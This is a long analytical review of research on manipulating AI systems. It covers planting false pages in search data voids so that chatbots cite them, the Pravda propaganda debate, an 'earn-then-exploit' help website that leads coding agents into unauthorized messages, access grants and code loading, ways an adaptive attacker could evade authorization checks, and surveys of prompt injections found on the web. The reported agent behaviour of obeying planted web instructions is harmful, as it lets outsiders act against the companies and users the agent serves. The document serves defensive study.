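The researchers divided the pages among three kinds of site. High-visibility pages went on a domain more than six years old that other sites linked to and Google indexed automatically. Medium-visibility pages went on new sites at GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, and the researchers submitted each page to Google by hand. Low-visibility pages also went on new GitHub sites, but nobody submitted them.

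They asked about each page in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave nine answers per page and 504 in total:

| Visibility | Pages | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Perplexity Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pages | 56 | 30% | 33% | 30% | 31% |

The attacker's page appeared in 31% of all answers and in 42.3% of those about high- and medium-visibility pages. The low-visibility pages never appeared in 135 answers. The true share of such pages that a chatbot would ever find could still be as high as about 18% (the 95% upper limit), because only 15 were tested. The researchers collected these answers 25 days after publication, so a search engine might discover some of the pages later.

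The only planned difference between the low and medium visibility levels was that someone had submitted the page to Google, which is free. This raised the success rate from 0% to 29%. An established domain, which takes years to build or money to buy, raised it further to 56%. Guerra and colleagues conclude that visibility matters most and that attackers have to pay for it, but about half of the total gain came from the free step.

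The established domain raised Gemini's rate from 14% to 78% but made no clear difference on ChatGPT. Gemini showed the attacker's page twice as often as ChatGPT on that domain but only a third as often on the new sites. This complicates the paper's conclusion that users can't protect themselves by choosing another model. The three services performed alike on average, but the statistical analysis assumed that the differences between them would be the same on every kind of site.

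Google's spam policy makes using an established domain somewhat risky. It forbids buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little value, and placing outside content on a well-ranked site mainly to exploit that site's ranking. An attacker who breaks these rules may lose the investment if Google notices, but a single plausible article on an otherwise normal site is hard to spot. The whole study cost $1,080, so the expense would deter few attackers.

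Pages varied widely in how often they appeared in answers. Of the 41 pages at the two higher levels, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine answers, and the other eight appeared in none. A page about green jackets at an AI conference appeared in all nine. Most of this variation remains unexplained. An attacker who publishes several unrelated claims can therefore expect some of them to work, but relying on one particular claim is a considerable risk.

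The answers also changed from day to day. Depending on the service, 66–77% of pages had the same outcome on each of the last five days. The researchers used the final run when more than 80% of outcomes matched those of the run before. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

### Cited, used or merely listed

Guerra and colleagues count an answer as a success if the service cited the attacker's page with a link (144 answers), used the page's content without a link (five), or only listed the page among its sources (seven). The last criterion is generous, but excluding those seven answers lowers the overall success rate only from 31.0% to 29.6%.

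Counting every citation as a success matters more, because an answer can cite a page and also contain a warning about it. Of the 149 answers that cited or used the attacker's content, 40 (26.8%) contained a warning, such as a remark that no official source confirmed the claim. Not counting these as successes lowers the rate to 22% overall and 30% at medium and high visibility.

Even this stricter rate doesn't measure how often a service endorsed the false claim, because the researchers identified citations by their links, and an answer might cite a page only for something true. For example, the page on "dual proof login shielding" described ordinary two-step login under a strange name.

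A sceptical tone made warnings more common but did little to keep the page out:

| Tone of the question | Attacker's page appeared | Warning, if cited or used |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% |

The differences in how often the page appeared were not statistically significant. In a further test, the researchers added two phrases from the attacker's page to the neutral questions, as if the user remembered more of the story. The page then appeared in 39% of answers, up from 31%. An attacker may therefore benefit from teaching people more of the page's vocabulary in advance.

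The attacker can also learn what ChatGPT searches for. Guerra and colleagues found that its web interface sent users' browsers a record of its internal search queries and the pages it retrieved. After they reported this, OpenAI removed some other internal data but deliberately leaves the queries and page addresses accessible because the interface uses them. Seeing the queries helps an attacker less in a data void than elsewhere, since almost any search on the subject will contain the rare term.

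### The wording of the page

GEO research suggests that certain kinds of writing make engines cite a page more. To decide which features to test, Guerra and colleagues first studied how ChatGPT treated ordinary web pages. They used 282 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, and recorded which of 15 features each page had. They then fitted the model

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β₁₅X₁₅.

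Here p is the probability that ChatGPT retrieves a page. X₁ is 1 if the page has the first feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the other X terms are defined the same way. The full model also allows for differences between questions. The odds of retrieval are p / (1 − p), and a feature with coefficient β multiplies them by e^β, which is called the odds ratio. For accurate technical terms, β was 0.82, so the odds were about 2.3 times as high. A second model of the same form gives the probability that ChatGPT cites a page it has retrieved.

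| Feature | Odds ratio for retrieval | Odds ratio for citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Citations in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Summary near the top | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |

These figures show only associations, because nobody changed a page to see whether ChatGPT would treat it differently. Pages with accurate technical terms may come from specialist sites that rank well for other reasons. It also seems implausible that fluent writing in itself makes a search engine avoid a page.

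The data-void experiment more directly tested five of the features that the first analysis had favoured. Of the 56 planted pages, 46 had all five and ten had none. The features made no detectable difference. Guerra and colleagues say they can rule out a twofold effect on the odds of success, which is a strong conclusion to draw from only ten pages without the features. Still, the result makes sense, because a page with hardly any competitors doesn't need to be better written than they are.

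### Why rare terms say little about contested queries

Every question in the experiment contained the attacker's term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assume that the attacker has already persuaded the user to ask about it, and they don't measure how often that would happen. The experiment doesn't cover a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children without naming Ulvexa.

Suppose 10,000 people read the forum post about Ulvexa and 1% of them ask a chatbot about it. At the rates measured for medium- and high-visibility pages, about 42 of the 100 answers would include the attacker's page, 30 of them without a warning. If only one reader in 1,000 asks, the numbers fall to about four and three. The attacker's success depends as much on the forum post getting people to ask as on the search engine. Germain's page had the same limit, since hardly anyone would have asked about hot-dog-eating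 journalists if he hadn't written about them.

On a contested query, such as the best treatment for a common illness, the attacker also has to outrank established pages. SearchGEO removed this difficulty by guaranteeing placement. Even if the search returns the attacker's page, the model also reads genuine sources that may contradict it.

Two single cases offer limited support for this explanation. Notopoulos's page failed after other pages had filled the void. Guerra and colleagues attached only one planted claim to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, and it appeared in one of nine answers, while planted claims about breaking news appeared in 49% of answers overall. The researchers didn't test contested queries, partly because it would be hard to separate the effect of competition from that of the topic.

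Manipulation can also affect subjects that already have some coverage. Gizmodo reports Germain's finding that Google's answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey came from press releases promoting the clinics. The clinics had distributed this material, which takes more effort than publishing one article on a personal site, and nobody measured how often it worked.

### The dispute over Russian propaganda

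Data voids are also a disputed explanation for why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the claims 34% of the time, debunked them 48% and gave no answer 18%, according to the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

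NewsGuard blamed what it called LLM grooming, saying that the network publishes huge numbers of pages to get its claims into the training data of language models or the search results that chatbots read.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 answers cast doubt on the claim or presented it as disputed.

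All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Three broad questions, including whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would affect answers to broad questions too. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda sites where better sources are missing.

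This explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers must have had another origin. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site. Its false answers may have been guesses, or they may have come from training, one of the routes NewsGuard had warned about. Claims learned in training leave no citation, so the study doesn't rule out grooming through training data. Copilot alone produced 28 of the 34 citations.

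Some of the opposing evidence comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports the institute's test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited sources connected to the Russian state. The rate was 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view, but still 11% for neutral ones. The neutral questions concerned heavily covered subjects, such as the obstacles to peace in Ukraine, so a lack of reliable pages can hardly explain all of these citations.

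This finding doesn't support NewsGuard's account of the Pravda network either. Only two links in the test led to Pravda sites, and many of the others went to well-known state media such as RT. A chatbot can cite RT without repeating a falsehood, and RT doesn't need a flood of copied pages to appear in search results. Maristany de las Casas says limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

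NewsGuard's later figures don't resolve the question. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, but the ten claims came from the news in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports the company's test of its own data products as the remedy.

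The two explanations are compatible. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's original report, describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The online journal Ridl also sees no contradiction between the two sets of findings. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a publisher that doesn't know where the gaps are could fill many of them by copying everything.

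Guerra and colleagues showed that one page can be enough to get a claim repeated in a data void, so a propaganda network doesn't need thousands of copies. They published only one page per claim, so they can't say how much additional copies would help. Publishing some invented claims on one site and similar claims on many would show this.

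## A help website that misleads coding agents

A false page in a data void can end up in a chatbot's answer. A false page can do more damage if a coding agent reads it, because the agent writes and runs programs and may hold logins to a company's systems. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who publishes a help website for coding agents. In this attack, which they call earn-then-exploit, the site gives an agent several correct steps for its task, then presents a harmful action as the next step.

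The attacker writes everything on the site, unlike someone who comments on another person's page, but has no access to the company, the agent or the search engine. Some defences don't cover this attacker. For example, the defence in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) protects agents from commenters and advertisers but assumes the website's operator is honest.

### Five useful steps and a harmful one

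In one of the study's examples, an agent has to link two business systems. It searches for a connector, the software that does this, and finds the attacker's marketplace. The first five pages explain how to install the connector, enter the connection details, match the event types, check the version and run a self-test. The agent can confirm that each step worked, and the user's task is complete after the last one.

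The sixth page is a notice that the integration also needs a set of rules from the marketplace. The agent downloads the rules, loads them and restarts the jobs, which lets the attacker run code where the company processes its orders. The agent then reports that everything is done.

The harmful page always uses a real feature of the company's software and describes it as required. It cites an invented policy, presents the action as a shortcut, and warns of a deadline and of what will fail if the agent doesn't act. The agent cannot check these claims locally.

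In this example, the agent installed the attacker's connector in the first step, so a real attacker could have put malicious code in the connector and skipped the remaining steps. The sixth page matters more for harms that don't require installing anything, such as sending a letter or deleting records.

### Results in 56 simulated companies

Xu and colleagues built 56 simulated company environments by combining eight kinds of work, such as IT operations, with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or weakening security. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the company's server in the way the attacker intended, regardless of what the agent reported. The agent could always finish the task by a slower, safe route.

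For comparison, they tested four ordinary injections with the same harmful goals. InjecAgent and AgentDojo use fixed templates, EIA fits its text to the page, and EVA improves its text by trial and error.

| Attack | Average | QwenCode (Qwen3.7-Plus) | ZCode (GLM-5.3-Flash) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-exploit | 71.4% | 60.7% | 67.9% | 85.7% |
| EIA | 32.1% | 48.2% | 25.0% | 23.2% |
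| EVA | 27.4% | 42.9% | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| AgentDojo | 21.4% | 30.4% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| InjecAgent | 19.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 16.1% |
| Helpful pages only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack got up to two tries in each environment and counted as a success if either worked. If the tries are independent, the average success rate for a single try is between about 47% and 71%. It is 47% if the attack is equally likely to work in every environment, and 71% if it always works in some environments and never works in the rest.

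Across the three agents, the attack got the agent to send an unauthorized message in the company's name in all 24 cases and to grant unauthorized access in 13 of 24. The study's account of individual agents is less reliable, because it reports that ZCode almost always resisted sending such messages, which contradicts the 24 successes.

In ZCode, the attack succeeded against the older model GLM-5.1 in 25.0% of environments, compared with 67.9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues say that the older model did more of its own checking and refused more often, while the newer one followed instructions more readily.

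### The effect of earlier help

The main comparison favours earn-then-exploit, because the ordinary injections came without any helpful steps. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two agents, giving three of the attacks the same amount of help:

| Attack | ZCode, no help | ZCode, five steps | Codex, no help | Codex, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-exploit | 37.5% | 67.9% | 25.0% | 85.7% |
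| EIA | 25.0% | 55.4% | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| EVA | 25.0% | 51.8% | 14.3% | 32.1% |

With equal help, earn-then-exploit's lead over EIA on ZCode shrank from 43 percentage points to 12.5. On Codex, earn-then-exploit without help succeeded in only one more environment than EIA, but with five helpful steps it led by 54 points. Earlier help made all three attacks more effective, and on Codex it had the largest effect when the harmful request continued the user's task.

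Xu and colleagues call this behaviour "trust-like" and don't claim that agents trust as people do. Going along with one request may be enough to make an agent go along with another, and this simpler explanation may account for part of the behaviour. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (2024) found that putting a harmless request before a malicious one nearly doubled the attack's success, even when the agent had no tool for the harmless request. The agent had received no useful help in those attacks. Researchers could test this explanation by having one website give the help and an unrelated one make the harmful request.

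A tool can earn an agent's trust the same way a website can. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and cause harm only when the agent's final call meets hidden conditions. That attacker must get the agent to use a malicious tool, whereas Xu and colleagues' attacker needs only a website.

Help alone isn't enough, though. When Xu and colleagues kept all five helpful steps but removed the invented policy from the last page, the attack's success rate on Codex fell from 85.7% to 12.5%, below the 25.0% for the complete last page with no help. Removing the shortcut, the warning, the deadline or the official-looking branding also kept the rate on Codex at 29% or less. ZCode was less sensitive, with rates of 41–54%.

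### Finding the site on the public web

In all of these attacks, the agents used a local search service that indexed the study's own pages instead of the public web, so the attacker's site didn't have to compete with everything else online.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues published harmless guides for all 56 scenarios on public domains, each with six useful steps. They gave ZCode the same tasks and let it search with Bing. It retrieved the intended site in 46 scenarios (82%) and followed its advice in 43 (77%). In the ten scenarios where it didn't find the site, public pages with similar titles ranked higher. In the three where it found the site but didn't follow the advice, it was cautious about using outside advice for internal company operations.

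Real sites might be harder to find than the ones in the study. The task prompts included what the study calls a "neutral retrieval hint", and the brands were fictional, so some searches may have been close to data voids. Xu and colleagues also don't say how old the domains were or how they got the pages indexed, which can both affect whether an AI service finds a page. It is also unclear how they accessed Bing, because they cite its search API in October 2026, but Microsoft says it retired the public version in August 2025.

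ZCode's harm rate of 67.9% already includes finding the site through the local search and following it. Multiplying that rate by the adoption rate of 76.8% counts those steps twice, so the result, about 52%, isn't a measured success rate for real attacks.

The two sets of successes may also overlap only partly, although both experiments used the same 56 scenarios. ZCode caused harm in 38 and adopted the public page in 43, so both happened in between 25 and 38 of them (45–68%). Even this range is weak evidence about real attacks, since no agent encountered a harmful page on the public web. A search engine might demote a site that contained one, and an agent might notice that other search results contradict the page. Codex and QwenCode weren't part of the public test.

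### What the attacker must know about the company

Xu and colleagues' attacker starts with minimal privileges but needs a lot of information. Before building the site, the attacker must know how the victim carries out the task, what the agent will search for, and a real but optional feature of the victim's system. The attacker must also find a claim the agent can't check and an authority it will accept.

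In a travel-reimbursement scenario, the attacker uses the harmful page to ask the agent to send a travel company a payment confirmation in the finance department's name. To make this convincing, the attacker has to know that the target company settles travel costs this way and that its system can send such letters. The attacker also presents the request as a shortcut compared with the target company's normal process, which pays out the next day.

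An outsider could learn much of this about widely used software from the manual or a trial account, and could then target many companies with one guide. To learn a company's own approval process, the attacker would probably need an insider or leaked documents. The attacker in the experiments always had correct information, so the results don't show how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack.

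The attacker in LoginTrap didn't need to know the user's task, but the experiment started the agent on the cloned page. A help website can attract agents through their own searches, but only if the attacker predicts the task.

Field evidence shows that coding agents inside real companies act on web documentation. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Alon Hertz scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies for documentation files written for AI agents. On 120 sites, these files named software packages or domains that nobody had registered.

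Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that contacted him when installed. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens followed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* names three of the agents that installed them. Hertz didn't need to know anyone's workflow, but the installation instructions came from companies' own documentation, and agents may be more careful with an unfamiliar help site.

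### Separating advice from authority to act

Xu and colleagues propose a defence called action-authorization separation (AAS). A website may advise the agent on how to do a task, but it can't authorize a sensitive action. The agent may take such an action a only if it passes three checks:

Allow(a) = Source(a) ∧ Necessary(a) ∧ Authorized(a),

where ∧ means "and". The source check requires that the action come from the user or a company rule, or that the user explicitly approve it. The necessity check requires that no safe route to the goal exist without it. The authorization check looks up whether the company permits that operation for whoever requested it, and refuses anything not listed. In the connector example, the harmful action fails all three.

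AAS reduced the attack's success rate from 67.9% to 0% on ZCode and from 85.7% to 0% on Codex. Both agents completed every task with AAS, up from 93% and 95% without a defence. With only 56 environments per agent, the attack's true success rate against AAS could be as high as about 5% (the 95% upper limit). Prompt-based versions of four existing defences let through 0–21% of attacks, but these aren't fair tests of the originals. The real CaMeL, for instance, enforces its rules in software outside the model.

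The benchmark may also overstate how well AAS works in practice. Every environment had a safe route by design, so the necessity check alone could rule out every harmful action. For the same reason, full task completion doesn't show how well AAS handles tasks that require a sensitive action. Taken literally, the rule would even block an action the user had explicitly requested if a safe alternative existed.

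A larger weakness is that AAS is only text in the agent's system prompt, so the model has to apply the checks itself. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, compared a written policy with a check outside the model. In one scenario, a browser agent had to summarize a page containing a two-sentence instruction to clear an "access review". Without a defence, the agent approved a third party's access to the user's account every time.

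Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize access, and 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. Only 1 of 10 succeeded with the same instruction on another version of the pages, which labelled the untrusted content. The measured success of a prompt-based defence can therefore depend heavily on the test pages.

The outside check compared each request with a list of permissions named in the user's task, which the service received before the agent started. It stopped the attack in all 70 runs and allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. However, Hossen gave the service a correct list of permissions, which a real system would have to derive from users' ordinary requests.

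*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a system that places similar checks between the agent and its tools. If a user asks an agent to find a report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the report's location but can't add another recipient. In the four main tests, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time with SARA, compared with 16–33% without a defence. All of these attacks used fixed templates.

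### How an attacker could adapt

Xu and colleagues tested AAS only against attacks that didn't take it into account. This matters because, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences examined, even though most had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

An attacker who knew about AAS could target each check. To pass the source check, the attacker could write the website so that the agent asks the user for approval. In Hossen's experiment, the outside check blocked the agent's request, but in 49 of 53 runs of the access-review attack, the agent's final answer told the user to approve it. An employee who trusts the agent might follow that advice.

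To pass the necessity check, the attacker could write on the website that the safe route no longer works, which the agent may be unable to verify. To pass the authorization check, the attacker could choose an action missing from the company's list of sensitive operations, or change a detail of a permitted action, such as the account that receives a payment. Hossen's check catches such changes only for details that it compares with the user's task.

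The attacker might also hide where the advice came from. If the agent copies it into a project file and reads it again later, the advice may look like the company's own. SARA guards against this within a single task by recording which actions and values were suggested by outside content, so they don't gain authority when they appear later in the agent's history.

A website owner can test the attack on their own copy of the agent before publishing it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest query limit tested.

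Checks outside the model may resist attacks better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which compares each tool call with a set of rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used one handmade attack on a small model, so the result isn't conclusive.

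OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends limiting the damage an agent can do even when someone has deceived it, and compares the agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds. A similar cap on payments would hold even if the agent believed everything on a help website, but the attacker could still steal up to the limit.

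## What prompt injections on the public web look like

Researchers designed almost all of the attacks described so far. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases to find out what other people plant (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They confirmed 15,387 injections, most of them from website owners who wanted to confuse or keep out bots. Attempts at theft and fraud were rare and crude, but searching for known phrases is better at finding crude attacks than subtle ones.

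### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made up about half of its October 2025 collection. Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases, including many ways of telling a model to ignore its instructions. They searched for these phrases in each page's text, code and HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display).

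This produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers judged similar matches as a group and the remaining unclear ones individually, but accepted every match in a header as genuine. They confirmed 12,075 injections (43% of the matches) on 9,676 pages and 285 sites, or about one page in 124,000 and one site in 87,000. Injections were still very rare in this sample, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

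The other 3,312 injections came from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers. The researchers searched them for known phrases, so the results add examples but don't show how common injections are. These results also account for most of the 2,042 sites in the full dataset.

Most of the injections reuse wording found in others. The 15,387 injections follow 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of the cases. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, which appears 3,504 times on 373 sites. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed text forever, appears on 1,018 sites, half of all the sites with injections. Almost the same number of sites use a header called X-LLM, so a single operator or piece of software may be behind most of these. One site repeats the same claim to be the authoritative source on 540 of its pages. Probably far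 fewer than 15,387 people therefore decided to plant an injection.

### Site owners, advertisers and commenters

For the Common Crawl injections, the researchers worked out who had written each one:

| Who planted the text | Injections | Share of injections | Sites | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 | 63% |
| Content owners, such as job advertisers on a jobs site | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 | 9% |
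| Users, in comments and similar places | 220 | 1.8% | 81 | 28% |

Injections in user comments make up only 1.8% of the total but appear on 28% of the affected sites. A site operator can add a header to thousands of pages at once, while a commenter usually writes one comment at a time. The 1.8% figure therefore understates how common the commenters studied in WASP and *Mind the Web* are as a source of injections, though the evidence comes from only 127 pages.

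The researchers then labelled the purpose of all 15,387 injections. Many have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Purpose | Injections | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | 58% | Return random numbers instead of a summary |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | Don't use this text to train a model |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 20% | Include a certain phrase in a job application |
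| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 10% | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal the system prompt or access keys |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive text as offensive and content-protection text as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 sites have both (disruptive text appears on 1,864 and protective text on 1,795). Many of the owners of these sites probably want to spoil the output of bots that copy their pages, so counting all disruption as hostile would greatly exaggerate the number of attackers.

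According to the security site Securelist, people who advertise freelance work plant injections to detect the bots that compete to answer their posts first. Job seekers plant them for employers, hoping that an automated screener will rank them higher.

Injections seem to be much more common in documents that their writers expect an AI system to judge. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports injections in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. This rate is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages, although the two counts used different methods. Walsh also mentions injections in academic preprints and a US court filing.

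### Hidden from readers and often from agents

Human visitors would see almost none of these injections. About 70% are in places that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and data for search engines. The other 4,608 are in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of the injections were present but hidden, for example by white text on a white background, and only 236 were visible. Most of the rest were no longer there. Khodayari and colleagues classify about 87% of all the injections as hidden.

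Over half of the affected pages carry an injection in a header, which may hide it from the agent as well as from human visitors. Many tools that fetch pages for a model pass on only the text, so the injection fails without reaching the model.

Many injections stay up for a long time. The researchers looked for older copies of the Common Crawl pages and found that 93% of the available copies from three months earlier already contained an injection, as did 66% of those from a year earlier. But this method misses any injection removed before October 2025. Of the injections written as text in ordinary page elements, about a third were gone within the next three months. Listings expire and owners edit their pages, and some sites may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different version of the page.

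### How often models obey

To test whether these injections work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 with different wording and asked 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers checked each answer by hand.

The last column of the table leaves out trials in which the model produced no usable answer:

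| Format of the page | Followed the injection | No usable answer | Followed, excluding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Across all formats, models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The two closed-source models did so in 5 of 800. The paper's abstract gives a peak rate of 8%, but this applies only to the three smallest models reading plain text. Elsewhere, the paper contrasts that 8% with rates of 0.2–1.1% for formats that keep the page's structure. Those lower rates are averages for all 13 models, so the fair comparison is with the 13-model average for plain text, 3.9%.

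Khodayari and colleagues suggest that structure helps because the code shows that the injected text is hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like part of the article. They warn that some of the low rates for HTML and full responses may come from pages too long for the model to read. The last column shows that this makes little difference if the failed trials would otherwise have gone like the rest. The benefit of structure could be larger than it appears, because converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, so some of the 100 injections presumably never reached the model in that format.

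The closed-source models warned the user about the injection in 25% of trials, and the small models did so in 5%. In six cases, a model identified the injection but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

These rates measure how often people's current attempts succeed against a model that writes summaries. A summarizer that outputs random numbers has failed at its task but hasn't harmed anything else. The trials didn't include agents that can send money or delete files. Most of the injections also aren't tailored to the user's task, although tailoring made attacks more effective in WASP.

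### Google's scan and later counts

In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of Common Crawl. It also started with known phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on the page, and finally had people review the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. One prank told the assistant to tweet like a baby bird, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. A more hostile site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

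A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and saw few signs that anyone was using the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. This is useful evidence because attackers could have copied those prompts with almost no effort.

Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish the counts, and a rise from 25 to 33 would also be 32%. It also didn't say whether it adjusted for snapshot size, which varies between two and three billion pages.

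In a later study, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) of the security company Signals Corps checked the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. Of 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems, only 30 sent injections, and 22 of those were pranks. Most of the others pointed agents to further resources, such as an llms.txt file, which a site publishes to guide AI systems. The company also examined the llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts. The sample and methods differ too much from Khodayari and colleagues' to show whether header injections have become rarer.

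Andrews also tested three Claude models in the coding agent Claude Code. By default, they detected the planted headers and didn't act on them. But when the user had made the ordinary-sounding request to follow any instructions on the site, they followed the planted text in seven of nine tests.

Google said it would study social media separately because Common Crawl contains little of it, but that study doesn't appear to have been published by early December 2026. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) is a partial substitute. It examines Moltbook, a social network where AI agents both write and read the posts, so its results are weak evidence about LinkedIn or Facebook. Keane classified 10% of 137,014 items as injections. The paper reports 18.85% for a smaller, earlier sample, but its count of 4,209 injections among 47,735 items works out at 8.8%. Keane attributes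 the difference between the samples to one very active account, but these counts imply that the rate hardly changed.

### Fraud attempts and confirmed harm

Security companies look specifically for malicious pages and have found more serious attempts. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes pages that tell an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes or make a donation. An advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 injections meant to get it past an AI system that reviews ads. The injections carried the same message, hidden in many different ways in case a filter caught some of them.

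In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in only about 1% of injections (157). The share of destructive injections is higher in Unit 42's data partly because Unit 42 classifies injections by their intended effect. A one-line comment with an instruction to delete a database counts as attempted data destruction with "critical" severity, even if it is unlikely to work.

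AI systems that check content for abuse are a natural target because a fraudster knows they will read the page, whether or not a search engine returns it. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts with planted instructions aimed at the company's detection systems.

Other attackers have tried to make their pages easier to find. The security company Zscaler documented two campaigns, a payment scam disguised as software documentation and a fake cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that in both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings to make their sites appear higher in the results. Most laboratory studies treat getting a page returned and getting an agent to obey it as separate problems, but these attackers worked on both. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill,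 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks.

Finding a request on a web page for an agent to pay $5,000 doesn't show that any agent has paid. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in real use. The two Common Crawl studies also describe planted text, not victims. But victims might not notice an attack. A company whose agent scored a job applicant too highly would have no obvious reason to investigate, and a person who lost money might never learn that a web page had caused the payment.

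### What a web scan can't see

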